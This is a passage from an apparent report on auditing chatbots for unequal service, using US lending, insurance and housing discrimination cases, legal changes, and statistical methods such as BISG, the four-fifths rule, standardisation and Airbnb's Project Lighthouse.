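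In 2016 federal authorities sued BancorpSouth, a Mississippi-based bank. The Justice Department's complaint, *United States of America and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. BancorpSouth Bank*, alleged, among other things, that the bank told loan officers to reject minority applicants more quickly and to withhold credit assistance from "borderline" ones. The evidence included a recording of a manager giving such instructions. According to Subject to Inquiry's *BancorpSouth Bank Agrees to Pay More Than $10 Million to Settle Charges* (2016), the bank's general policy allowed officers to help marginal applicants improve their credit.

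The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, had also sent testers to six of the bank's branches in 2013. Pairs of testers, one Black and one white, posed as first-time home buyers and visited the same branch within 10 days of each other. The Black tester in each pair had slightly better finances, such as a higher income and less debt, so finances could not explain why loan officers treated Black testers worse on average. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Department of Justice Action Requires BancorpSouth* describes staff giving Black testers information that would restrict them to smaller loans.

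The testers only asked about loans, so the difference in treatment lay entirely in what BancorpSouth told them and how. The CFPB had never used testers to support a discrimination claim, although other agencies and housing groups had done so for decades. The bank settled for $10.6 million, so no court ruled on the strength of the tests. Visits to six branches are too few to measure the size of a gap precisely, and the authorities also relied on the recording and on lending statistics.

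A counterfactual test checks a chatbot for unequal treatment much as testers checked loan officers, but a company can run it thousands of times in an afternoon. For lenders, it may also have a legal advantage. Federal law prevents regulators and applicants from obtaining the results of a voluntary "self-test" if the lender corrects any likely violation. The FDIC's *Fair Lending — Appendix* (2025) explains that a self-test must create information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other records of credit transactions. Sending testers qualifies, but reanalysing old files does not. By the same logic, the protection would probably cover a counterfactual test with invented applicants but not a review of real conversations about loans. Companies need that kind of observational monitoring to find most gaps other than reactions to names.

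### Slower service from an insurer

*Huskey v. State Farm* is a suit about unequal treatment in home insurance. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, filed it in December 2022, and a second homeowner later joined her. They allege that the program State Farm uses to predict which claims might be fraudulent is biased, so that Black customers face more hurdles than white customers.

The plaintiffs suing State Farm want to represent Black policyholders who had to submit extra paperwork, dealt with claims staff three or more times, or waited more than a month. A customer could meet any of these criteria and still receive the full payment. *State Farm Discriminates Against Black Homeowners When Processing Insurance Claims* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that delays leave Black customers with "a less valuable product" than white customers get. The same argument would apply to a chatbot that makes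 some customers ask several times.

The plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2022) did not have State Farm's own claims data, which would be the best evidence, so their original complaint relied on a survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners. In September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois found the survey enough to let a disparate-impact claim go ahead. She dismissed other claims, including one that State Farm had made homes "unavailable", but held that home insurance is closely enough connected with housing sales for part of the Fair Housing Act to apply.

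The case has moved slowly since then. In a February 2024 order, included in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a second judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure" either. He therefore limited the first stage of evidence-gathering to algorithmic tools for sorting claims, beginning with which ones State Farm used, and postponed the exchange of claims statistics. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to make it hand over more. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, and no court has decided whether Black customers face more trouble.

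A chatbot's users would at least know which tool had served them badly. But they would face the same delay in getting the company's records, and the company might have replaced the model several times by then.

### Monitoring when nobody records race

Mortgages are the easiest American loans to monitor. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and to report the answers with the lending decision. Analysts can then compare lenders' records. A complaint against BancorpSouth alleged that the bank drew 3.2 percent of its Memphis-area mortgage applications from neighbourhoods where more than 80 percent of residents were minorities, while its competitors drew 17.6 percent. It also alleged that Black borrowers paid 0.30 to 0.64 percentage points more than similar white borrowers.

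For most other loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, so regulators and lenders estimate it, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers at the RAND Corporation published this method in 2009 for studying differences in health care. BISG starts with US Census Bureau data on the share of people with each common surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group. It then adjusts those shares according to where the applicant lives.

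To simplify the arithmetic, suppose everyone is either Black or white and 30 percent of people with a borrower's surname are Black. Her neighbourhood has 0.02 percent of the country's Black population and 0.005 percent of its white population.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 30% | 70% |
| Share of the group living in the neighbourhood | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| The two multiplied | 0.006% | 0.0035% |
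| Estimated probability | 63% | 37% |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the two, which gives a probability of 0.006 ÷ 0.0095, or about 63 percent, that she is Black. Based on her surname alone, she was probably white, but adding her address makes it more likely that she is Black. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the neighbourhood, which is only roughly true. An analyst can then count her as 0.63 of a Black borrower and 0.37 of a white one, or count as Black only those borrowers whose probability of being Black exceeds a cut-off such as 80 percent.

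The method became controversial in 2013, when the CFPB and the Justice Department used it against Ally Financial, a large car lender. Dealers arranged Ally's loans and could add a mark-up to the interest rate Ally had set. Neither the dealers nor Ally recorded borrowers' race. Using BISG, the agencies estimated that Black borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers, Asian borrowers 0.22 points more and Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more. The difference cost a typical borrower $200 to $300 over the life of the loan. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to about 235,000 borrowers and an $18 million penalty.

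Lenders objected that the method exaggerated the harm. A study that their trade association commissioned in 2014 tested BISG on mortgage applicants, whose real race was on file, and found that it overcounted Black applicants by about 40 percent. Republicans in Congress later published internal documents in which CFPB staff acknowledged that their estimates could be too high.

An overcount does not necessarily inflate the total overcharge, though. Suppose a lender overcharged 10,000 Black borrowers by $300 each, or $3 million, and BISG counts 14,000 Black borrowers. If the extra 4,000 are white people who paid the normal rate, including them lowers the average overcharge to about $214, and the total is still $3 million. The total becomes too high if the 4,000 also paid more than other white borrowers, perhaps because they live near dealers who charge everyone more. Critics made a related argument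 that the authorities had left out legitimate reasons for price differences, such as local competition.

A bank that used BISG to check its chatbot could understate or overstate the gap in accuracy between Black and white customers. Suppose the chatbot is right 85 percent of the time for Black customers and 95 percent of the time for white ones. If 40 percent of the people counted as Black are white, measured accuracy for that group will be 89 percent, and the 10-point gap will look like a 6-point gap. But BISG gives Black customers the highest probability of being Black when they live in mainly Black neighbourhoods. If these customers are also the most likely to write in African American English, an analysis limited to high-probability cases could overstate the gap for Black customers as a whole.

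Ally's borrowers with an estimated probability of at least 95 percent of belonging to a minority group were to receive a cheque automatically, while those between 50 and 95 percent had to confirm that they were eligible. Critics pointed out that some of the money could go to white people. BISG is reasonably good at estimating an average for a large group but poor at identifying any one person's race or ethnicity, so a company should not use it to decide which customers get a different version of a chatbot.

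In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on discrimination in car lending, although the Ally settlement stood.

### Settlements that kept companies measuring

Most settlements pay for past harm and end there. Two agreements with technology companies instead required repeated measurement, with an outsider checking the results.

Upstart runs an AI system that banks use to assess personal loans. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, asked for quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the criticism but, without an order from any regulator, agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending.

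The monitor estimated applicants' race with BISG and found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It then searched for a less discriminatory alternative by building other versions of the model and comparing their accuracy and approval rates. The work ended in 2024 with a disagreement about how much accuracy, if any, a lender should have to give up to reduce a disparity.

The same disagreement could arise over chatbots. Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier sections uses a model that scores 95 percent for most customers and 85 percent for the one in ten who write in African American English. It could switch to a model that scores 93 and 90 percent. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 3, but average accuracy would fall from 94 to 92.7 percent. No American statute specifies whether the second model is an adequate alternative. A company doesn't have to choose if it can improve the worse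 answers without harming the rest, which is possible more often with answers than with loans.

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta avoided such a dispute by setting numerical targets. The department alleged that Facebook's software showed housing adverts to some groups more than others. Meta agreed to compare the people eligible to see each advert with those who saw it. By the end of 2023, the difference by sex had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of housing adverts, and the difference by estimated race had to be 10 percent or less for 81 percent. An outside firm checked the figures every four months, and a federal court could oversee the agreement until June 2026.

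The targets allowed almost one advert in five to miss the standard for race, and they covered only who saw an advert, not who found a home. But because the targets defined success in advance, Meta did not have to persuade a judge that each remaining difference was justified, and the reviewer did not have to argue over what to count.

### The federal retreat

In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The new version took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that the Act does not provide for such a test. The change follows the president's 2025 order against disparate-impact liability.

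The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on the wording of the credit statute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Court held that these words refer to an action's consequences, not just the state of mind behind it. The credit statute has no such phrase and only makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other listed characteristics.

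A weak point in this argument is that another section of the Fair Housing Act, on property loans, also lacks such a phrase, yet the Court still allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination, and that the credit statute has no similar exemption. The bureau also has to account for a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. The bureau gives the report little weight because Congress did not enact it as law.

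The CFPB also objects on policy grounds, fearing that lenders will balance results by race to avoid being sued and that the added burden on AI developers could hold back models that would expand access to credit. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts, under presidents of both parties, cannot have agreed on a misreading for fifty years. It adds that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself. Other critics point out that punitive damages under the statute depend partly on "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional", which seems to imply that a lender can break the law unintentionally. The CFPB answers that this wording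 might simply distinguish degrees of intent.

The statute supports the critics' reading more than the bureau admits, but the earlier agreement that the Act allows disparate-impact claims also had weaker support in the courts than it seems. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts accepted such claims with little discussion, and two others assumed without deciding that they were possible.

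Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, SolasAI and others sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. SolasAI's software helps lenders find less discriminatory alternatives. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts appeals and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October.

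For a lender's chatbot, the change matters most when the chatbot serves some customers worse because it handles their language poorly. If it misunderstands African American English and nobody intended it to, the CFPB no longer considers the result a violation of the credit statute. It is still unlawful for a lender to give customers worse answers because of their race, or to adopt a neutral rule as a deliberate stand-in for race.

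The CFPB also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban no longer covers "acts or practices", only words and images, so it can still apply to a chatbot's answers. But the lender must know, or have reason to know, that the statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the example of telling someone "don't bother applying" after learning that the person is retired. A merely vague or incomplete answer would rarely meet this standard, even if it led the customer to give up.

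Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep using proxies such as BISG to check their own results. The CFPB declined, saying an adequate answer would be too detailed for a regulation. It did not forbid the practice, but a cautious lender could take the lack of confirmation as a reason to stop checking.

### What remains under housing and state law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home-equity loans and other housing matters. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its regulation on these claims. Repeal would remove the department's explanation of how to prove a case, but it could not overrule *Inclusive Communities*.

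That decision also made these claims harder to win. A Texas nonprofit had complained that a state agency awarded tax credits for low-income housing mainly to projects in Black neighbourhoods. The Court required "robust causality", meaning that a plaintiff has to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. The nonprofit eventually lost because it could not identify such a policy. Someone suing over a mortgage lender's chatbot would therefore have to show more than unequal accuracy rates. A test showing that accuracy fell when only the dialect of the questions changed would be good evidence of the cause, and the lender's decision to use the chatbot without checking it could serve as the policy.

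State law can reach further. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's AI model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models regularly, look for less discriminatory alternatives and report to the attorney general. The state treated the failure to test as a fault in itself, much as the Federal Trade Commission had with Rite Aid.

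States are also the main regulators of insurance, and several do more than punish bad results. Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. (It is separate from the state's repealed AI Act.) Its definition of insurance practices includes marketing and claims management as well as pricing, so it could apply to a claims chatbot. The state's rules began with life insurance in 2023 and expanded to car and health insurance in 2025. They require insurers to set up a system for governing and testing their models and to report on it.

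A 2023 draft rule in Colorado shows what more specific testing might involve. Life insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their first name, surname and address. If a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points, and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, the insurer would have had to find out which data caused it.

In July 2024, New York's financial regulator issued a circular that sets out an internal procedure for insurers resembling the steps of a disparate-impact case. An insurer should check whether a model disproportionately affects a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate explanation and, even if it finds one, search for a less discriminatory alternative. The circular suggests several statistics for the first step but prescribes none. It applies only to decisions about whom to insure and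 at what price, so it doesn't cover customer service.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have adopted it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI across their business, including in claims. The programme should include testing for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, and should also cover systems bought from other companies. The bulletin sets no metric, and regulators check compliance mainly by asking for documents.

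### What carries over to chatbots

Lending cases are easiest to settle when customers' demographic information is on record. In the BancorpSouth case, the authorities already knew the borrowers' race and could argue about prices, whereas the Ally case became a dispute about using surnames to infer race. Banks and insurers could ask customers to volunteer demographic information for testing, subject to the limits on asking loan applicants. A shop usually lacks even the names and addresses that BISG uses to estimate race.

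The use of testers transfers to language models even better, since invented customers have a known identity and the company doesn't need anyone's personal data. Two further lessons from the Upstart and Meta agreements are that an outsider can check a company's figures without publishing its records, and that the parties should agree on a measure of success, and on what they will give up to achieve it, before they see the results. For example, a bank and its reviewer could agree in advance that no group may receive answers about repayments that are more than 3 percentage points less accurate than the average.

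Some of this experience does not transfer to chatbots. A loan application ends in a decision and a price, which can be compared directly. In one conversation, a chatbot may make a correct statement, omit a warning and answer a question the customer did not ask. A company has to decide which of these count as failures before it can compare groups, and people or AI graders then have to read the answers. The graders' mistakes may also differ between groups, a source of error that the Ally dispute did not have.

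Lenders also collect the same facts from every applicant, so an analyst can compare Black and white borrowers with the same income, debt and credit score. Chatbot users ask different questions in their own words. An analyst who compared only questions that followed the rules of formal English equally well would remove most of the dialect gap from the results, because the way people write causes it. It makes sense to adjust for a question's subject and difficulty, but not for its grammar.

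A lending model may stay in use long enough for a regulator to study several years of loans. The authorities examined BancorpSouth's lending from 2011 to 2013 and sued in 2016. A chatbot's developer, however, may change the model several times a year, and the business that runs it can rewrite its instructions overnight. Even a check every four months, as in the Meta settlement, could miss a faulty version. Companies therefore have to test when the system changes as well as on a fixed schedule, and record which version gave each answer.

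## Choosing what to measure and which users to compare

Before a company can test each version of its chatbot, it has to decide what counts as a failure, which groups to compare and how to tell who belongs to them. Each of these choices can change whether the chatbot appears fair.

### What counts as a good outcome

The most direct measure is correctness against a known answer. Staff at the pharmacy from the earlier sections could check replies about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets against a list of what a good reply must contain. The list would include points such as the main risk and advice to speak to a pharmacist. This works only for questions with a settled answer, and it doesn't show whether the customer understood the reply.

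The retail experiment by Seshadri and colleagues measured task completion, which is closer to what customers want. But for many questions, no record shows whether the customer succeeded, and the measure misses customers who gave up before explaining what they needed.

Software can easily count refusals by searching answers for typical phrases, but the result depends on which phrases it searches for. Haq and Saldías searched for outright refusals such as "I cannot" and for evasions such as "provide the full prompt". They checked 504 answers by hand and found that the search had caught 98.5 percent of the failures without flagging any good answer. Of the 38 outright refusals in the study, 15 went to the user who said he was White, more than to any other user, while the evasions went mostly to the user who said he was Black. A company that searched only for "I cannot" would have misidentified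 the worst-served group. It would also have to read some of the refusals, since a pharmacy chatbot may be right to decline to suggest a dose for a baby.

Most companies already have figures on repeat contacts, transfers to staff, complaints and customer satisfaction. All four are weak evidence of answer quality:

- A customer who asks the same question again the next day probably didn't get a useful answer, but one who gave up and went to a competitor looks like a success.
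- A transfer to staff may mean that the chatbot failed, or that the customer knew how to ask for a person.
- Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and think that complaining will help, and groups may differ in both respects.
- Satisfaction scores fail when users cannot tell that an answer is wrong. A customer whom the chatbot has wrongly told to take ibuprofen may give it five stars.

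These records are more useful for choosing which conversations to read than for judging whether a gap exists. To judge that, the pharmacy needs to use correctness or task completion as its main measure and count refusals and evasions separately.

### Why the same gap can pass or fail

Suppose a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time for one group and 90 percent for another. Members of the second group are twice as likely to get a wrong answer, because their error rate is 10 percent instead of 5. Comparing accuracy instead makes the service look close to equal, since 90 divided by 95 is about 0.95.

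The table shows how much the choice of calculation matters. Its last two rows use real figures from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), which compares how often guests in the United States perceived to be white and those perceived to be Black successfully booked the home they had chosen. The rate was higher for guests perceived to be white.

| Success rates | Difference | Lower success rate ÷ higher | Higher failure rate ÷ lower |
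|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 5 points | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| 99.5% and 98% | 1.5 points | 0.98 | 4.0 |
| 60% and 45% | 15 points | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Airbnb, 2021: 94.1% and 91.4% | 2.7 points | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| Airbnb, 2023: 96.2% and 94.8% | 1.4 points | 0.99 | 1.4 |

Airbnb reports that the gap was "nearly cut in half", which is true in percentage points. The relative risk of a failed booking fell much less, because failures became rarer for everybody. Guests perceived to be Black were 1.46 times as likely to have a booking fail in 2021 and 1.37 times as likely in 2023.

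Both calculations are valid. The difference in percentage points shows how many extra people in every hundred got a bad result, and the ratio of failure rates shows how much riskier the service is for one group. A 1.5-point gap hardly matters for questions about opening hours, but it could matter for questions about drug interactions. If a company publishes both groups' failure rates, readers can do either calculation themselves.

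Companies often judge the size of a gap by the "four-fifths rule", the 80 percent threshold for selection rates that featured in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in August 1978. The Guidelines use the term "adverse impact" for a substantial disparity. According to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, the rule was meant to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies and is not a legal definition of discrimination.

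The same document gives an example in which few people are rejected, much as an accurate chatbot fails few users. If employers rejected everyone with an arrest record, they would exclude 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of other white people. The selection rates would be 90 and 96 percent, which easily pass the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded and the figures cover the whole country.

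The rule can also flag a difference that may be due to chance. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would reverse the gap. Under the EEOC's regulations (2024), a difference too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the groups did not differ and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact anyway.

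Programmers tend to drop these exceptions when they turn the rule into software. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise popular fairness toolkits for treating a ratio of 0.8 as the legal test in any field. They explain that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and that the ratio changes if an analyst counts bad outcomes instead of good ones. The EEOC defended the rule by arguing that significance tests miss large, real differences when an employer hires few people. That argument is reasonable for a small employer but hardly applies to a chatbot with thousands of conversations a day.

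The rule may also soon lose its official standing. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) said in a June opinion that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain.

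### Which groups to compare

The applicable law determines the minimum set of groups to compare. A New Jersey shop should look at race and the state's other protected characteristics, while a British bank has to consider any group of customers that might fare worse. Group size also matters, because a company can't reliably measure accuracy for a group with thirty conversations. Under the Guidelines, employers should examine each racial or ethnic group that makes up at least 2 percent of the workforce or applicants.

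The four-fifths rule compares each group with the most successful one, but Watkins and colleagues note that software versions often use the majority group instead. When a minority gets the best service, this can miss a third group that is close to the majority but far behind the best-served users. Comparing a group with everyone else combined has a similar drawback, because a second badly served group lowers the average.

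The EEOC did not require employers to compare combinations of race and sex, such as Black women and white men. It reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to harm a subgroup. That assumption looks unsafe for chatbots, since the dialect gap in the retail experiment was widest among older people. A company that can't measure every combination could begin with those where it has a specific reason to expect worse service.

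### When groups ask different questions

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones, no matter who asks. Easy questions make up 80 percent of the questions from one group of users and 50 percent of those from another.

- First group: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent correct.
- Second group: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 percent correct.

The groups differ by 7.5 points even though the chatbot treats each kind of question the same for both. *Standardisation* removes this effect by calculating how each group would have fared with the same mix of questions:

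adjusted accuracy of group *g* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> × *a*<sub>gk</sub>

Here *a*<sub>gk</sub> is the group's accuracy on questions of type *k*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of that type in a common mix. If both groups ask the same number of questions, 65 percent of all questions are easy. Both groups then score 0.65 × 95 + 0.35 × 70 = 86.25 percent, and the gap disappears.

Now suppose the chatbot also gives the second group worse answers, with 92 percent of easy questions and 64 percent of hard ones correct. That group's raw accuracy falls to 78 percent, 12 points below the first group's. Its adjusted accuracy is 82.2 percent, about 4 points below. Roughly a third of the raw gap therefore comes from worse answers to the same kinds of question, and the rest from the mix of easy and hard questions. The split depends somewhat on the weights, since the adjusted gap would be 3.6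 points with the first group's mix and 4.5 with the second group's.

The method needs sensible categories and enough questions from each group in every category. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) sorted requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT into 66 tasks, such as writing a résumé or recommending a restaurant, but the tasks covered only about a third of requests. Even partial sorting can reveal differences between tasks that an overall average hides. When the researchers changed only the user's name, an AI grader found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs of answers overall. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the rate was above 2 percent when users asked for a story.

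Adjustment can also hide a real problem. In the *NaijaFacts* test, leading models did far worse on Nigerian statistics than on British ones. If a company standardised its results by the country each question was about, adjusted accuracy could be equal for Nigerian and British users even if Nigerians asking about their own country still got mostly wrong answers. The adjusted figure would correctly show that the chatbot doesn't react to who is asking, but it wouldn't measure how useful the chatbot is to Nigerians.

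A company can make the same mistake if it rates a question's difficulty by how often the chatbot gets it wrong. Every question in dialect may then count as difficult. A better test is whether a well-trained employee who understood the customer would also find the question hard.

No adjustment can account for questions that people never asked. Customers who have learned that the chatbot misunderstands them may use it only to check opening hours, which raises their group's accuracy. The safest course is to report both the raw gap, which describes what users experienced, and the adjusted gap, which helps to find the cause, and to investigate any large difference between them.

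### Finding out who belongs to which group

To make any of these comparisons with real users, a company needs some information about which groups they belong to. The table compares six approaches. The last two are mainly ways to keep sensitive labels away from the company, so they still depend on someone asking users about themselves or guessing.

| Approach | Cost | Coverage | Consent | Main source of error |
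|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Moderate, and recurs with each new sample | Only people who reply | Explicit | People who reply may differ from those who don't |
| Language and accessibility settings | Very low | Users who have changed a setting | Users chose the setting for another purpose | Many people who could use a setting never do |
| Names and addresses | Low | Customers whose details are on file | Usually none for this purpose | Wrong guesses about individuals |
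| Dialect detection | Low once the software works | Anyone who writes enough text | Usually none | Finds a way of writing, which is not the same as a group |
| Trusted third party | High | Users whose details the partner receives | Depends on the design | The partner's own mistakes |
| Encrypted computation | High | Users whose group someone has already recorded | Depends on how that person or body got the data | Same as in the underlying data |

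A survey is the only one of the six that always lets people describe themselves, so it is the best standard for checking the others. But if the pharmacy asks customers about their background at the end of a chat, it will miss those who left in frustration. Emailing the survey to a random sample of account holders avoids this, though many will ignore the message.

User settings work better for measuring some gaps in service quality than others. A customer who switches the chatbot to Spanish has shown which language she prefers, but settings don't identify one who struggles in English without switching. An accessibility setting may also reveal a disability, so under European law it can be as sensitive as an answer to a health question.

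BISG needs names and addresses, and many chatbots collect neither. Dialect detection needs only the message, and it measures something the model may react to. It is well suited to testing whether messages in African American English get worse answers, but it doesn't reliably count Black customers.

Encrypted computation lets separate organisations calculate a total without showing each other their records. Suppose a survey firm has recorded each customer's group as 1 for Black and 0 for anyone else. It splits each value into two random numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two independent bodies. For three customers, the values 1, 0 and 1 might become (17, −16), (−5, 5) and (8, −7). Neither body can learn anything from its own numbers. The pharmacy then tells both bodies which customers, identified by code numbers, received correct answers. If all three did, the first body's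 numbers add up to 20 and the second's to −18. The sum of these totals is 2, the number of Black customers who received correct answers. Real systems draw the random numbers from a much larger range and refuse to release totals for very small groups, since a total for one person would reveal that person's group. The protection fails if the two bodies combine their records.

### Project Lighthouse

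Airbnb built Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure differences in how people of different perceived races fare on its platform. Guests had reported that hosts turned them away because of their skin colour. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe a system that uses an outside partner to label users but prevents Airbnb from linking the labels to accounts. In simplified form, it works like this:

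1. An Airbnb analyst lists how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software blurs the list until at least *k* guests share every combination of numbers, a property called *k-anonymity*. For example, if two guests each had one acceptance but one had a single rejection and the other had two, both now show 1.5 rejections. The software deletes unusual guests, such as one with 11 acceptances.
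3. The software replaces account numbers with random codes. It puts the codes, first names and profile photos in a separate file and encrypts it so that only the partner can read it. Airbnb does not keep the link between codes and accounts.
4. The partner's staff judge each person's race from the name and photo, and return only the codes and their judgements.
5. If everyone with the same blurred numbers has the same perceived race, anyone who knew a guest's numbers could infer that guest's race. Airbnb therefore changes some labels at random until each such set contains at least two races.
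6. The analyst compares acceptance rates. The system automatically deletes the stored data after 30 days.

The team considered BISG but found it too inaccurate in preliminary research. It also barred the partner from using face-analysis software, which it believed needed more scrutiny. Human judgement suited the purpose because hosts who discriminate react to how a guest looks, not to how the guest identifies.

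Blurring the data reduces precision somewhat. In simulations with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, it raised the smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20 percent, depending on *k*. Airbnb can make up for this with a larger sample. According to The Spokesman-Review, the first published results used 750,000 requests. Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* how Airbnb has since extended the system to other parts of its service. Analysts now check how much information the blurring destroys before anyone judges a user's race. If the small example above is extended to five guests, blurring leaves the remaining guests' acceptance numbers unchanged, but the correlation between original and blurred rejection numbers is only 0.58. An analyst can see such a loss in advance and avoid collecting racial data that would be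 too poor to use.

The results also helped Airbnb find a cause of the gap. Guests perceived to be Black or Latino had fewer reviews from past stays, and guests without reviews were less likely to get a booking. Airbnb made it easier for people who travel with a friend to get their own reviews, widened access to instant booking and made pending requests more prominent for hosts. If it had compared only guests with the same review history, it would have removed part of the gap from its figures and might have missed one of these remedies. Success rates rose for every group between 2021 and 2023, but Airbnb attributes only part of the rise to its changes, and the published figures don't show how much.

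A chatbot company could copy much of this. It would first grade the conversations and then enter only the number of right and wrong answers for each user, since the text of a conversation is too distinctive to blur in the same way. But shops rarely have profile photos, and photos are of little use for studying how a chatbot treats users when it has no access to their appearance. A partner could ask users about themselves instead. In the EU, Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data would make the exchange with a partner legally risky unless users consented. Airbnb limits the project to the United States, where, according to its help page, users who object have to tell the company not to use their photo. This opt-out system gives the project wide coverage, but not objecting is a weaker form of consent than completing a survey.

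### What wrong labels do to the result

Labelling errors can shrink a measured gap whatever method produced the labels, as they do with BISG. If the errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers, a company can calculate how much the gap shrinks. Suppose the chatbot is right 94 percent of the time for white customers and 91 percent for Black customers, a true gap of 3 points. Of the customers labelled Black, 80 percent are Black and the rest are white. Of those labelled white, 90 percent are white and the rest are Black. The measured gap would then be 2.1 points.

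- Labelled white: 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 91 = 93.7 percent correct.
- Labelled Black: 0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × 94 = 91.6 percent correct.

The measured gap is 2.1 points. With two groups, the measured gap always equals the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the sum of the two shares of correct labels minus 1, here 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A company that knows these shares, perhaps from a small survey, can divide 2.1 by 0.7 to recover the true gap of 3 points.

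This correction assumes that mislabelled customers get answers as good as other members of their true group do. Dialect detection can violate that assumption. Suppose a fifth of Black customers write in African American English and get correct answers 85 percent of the time, while the other four-fifths get them 92.5 percent of the time. The average for Black customers is then 91 percent, but software that labels only the dialect writers as Black will report 85 percent. If nearly everyone else is white, the true 3-point gap between Black and white customers will look like almost 9 points. Dividing by a correction factor would exaggerate the gap further.

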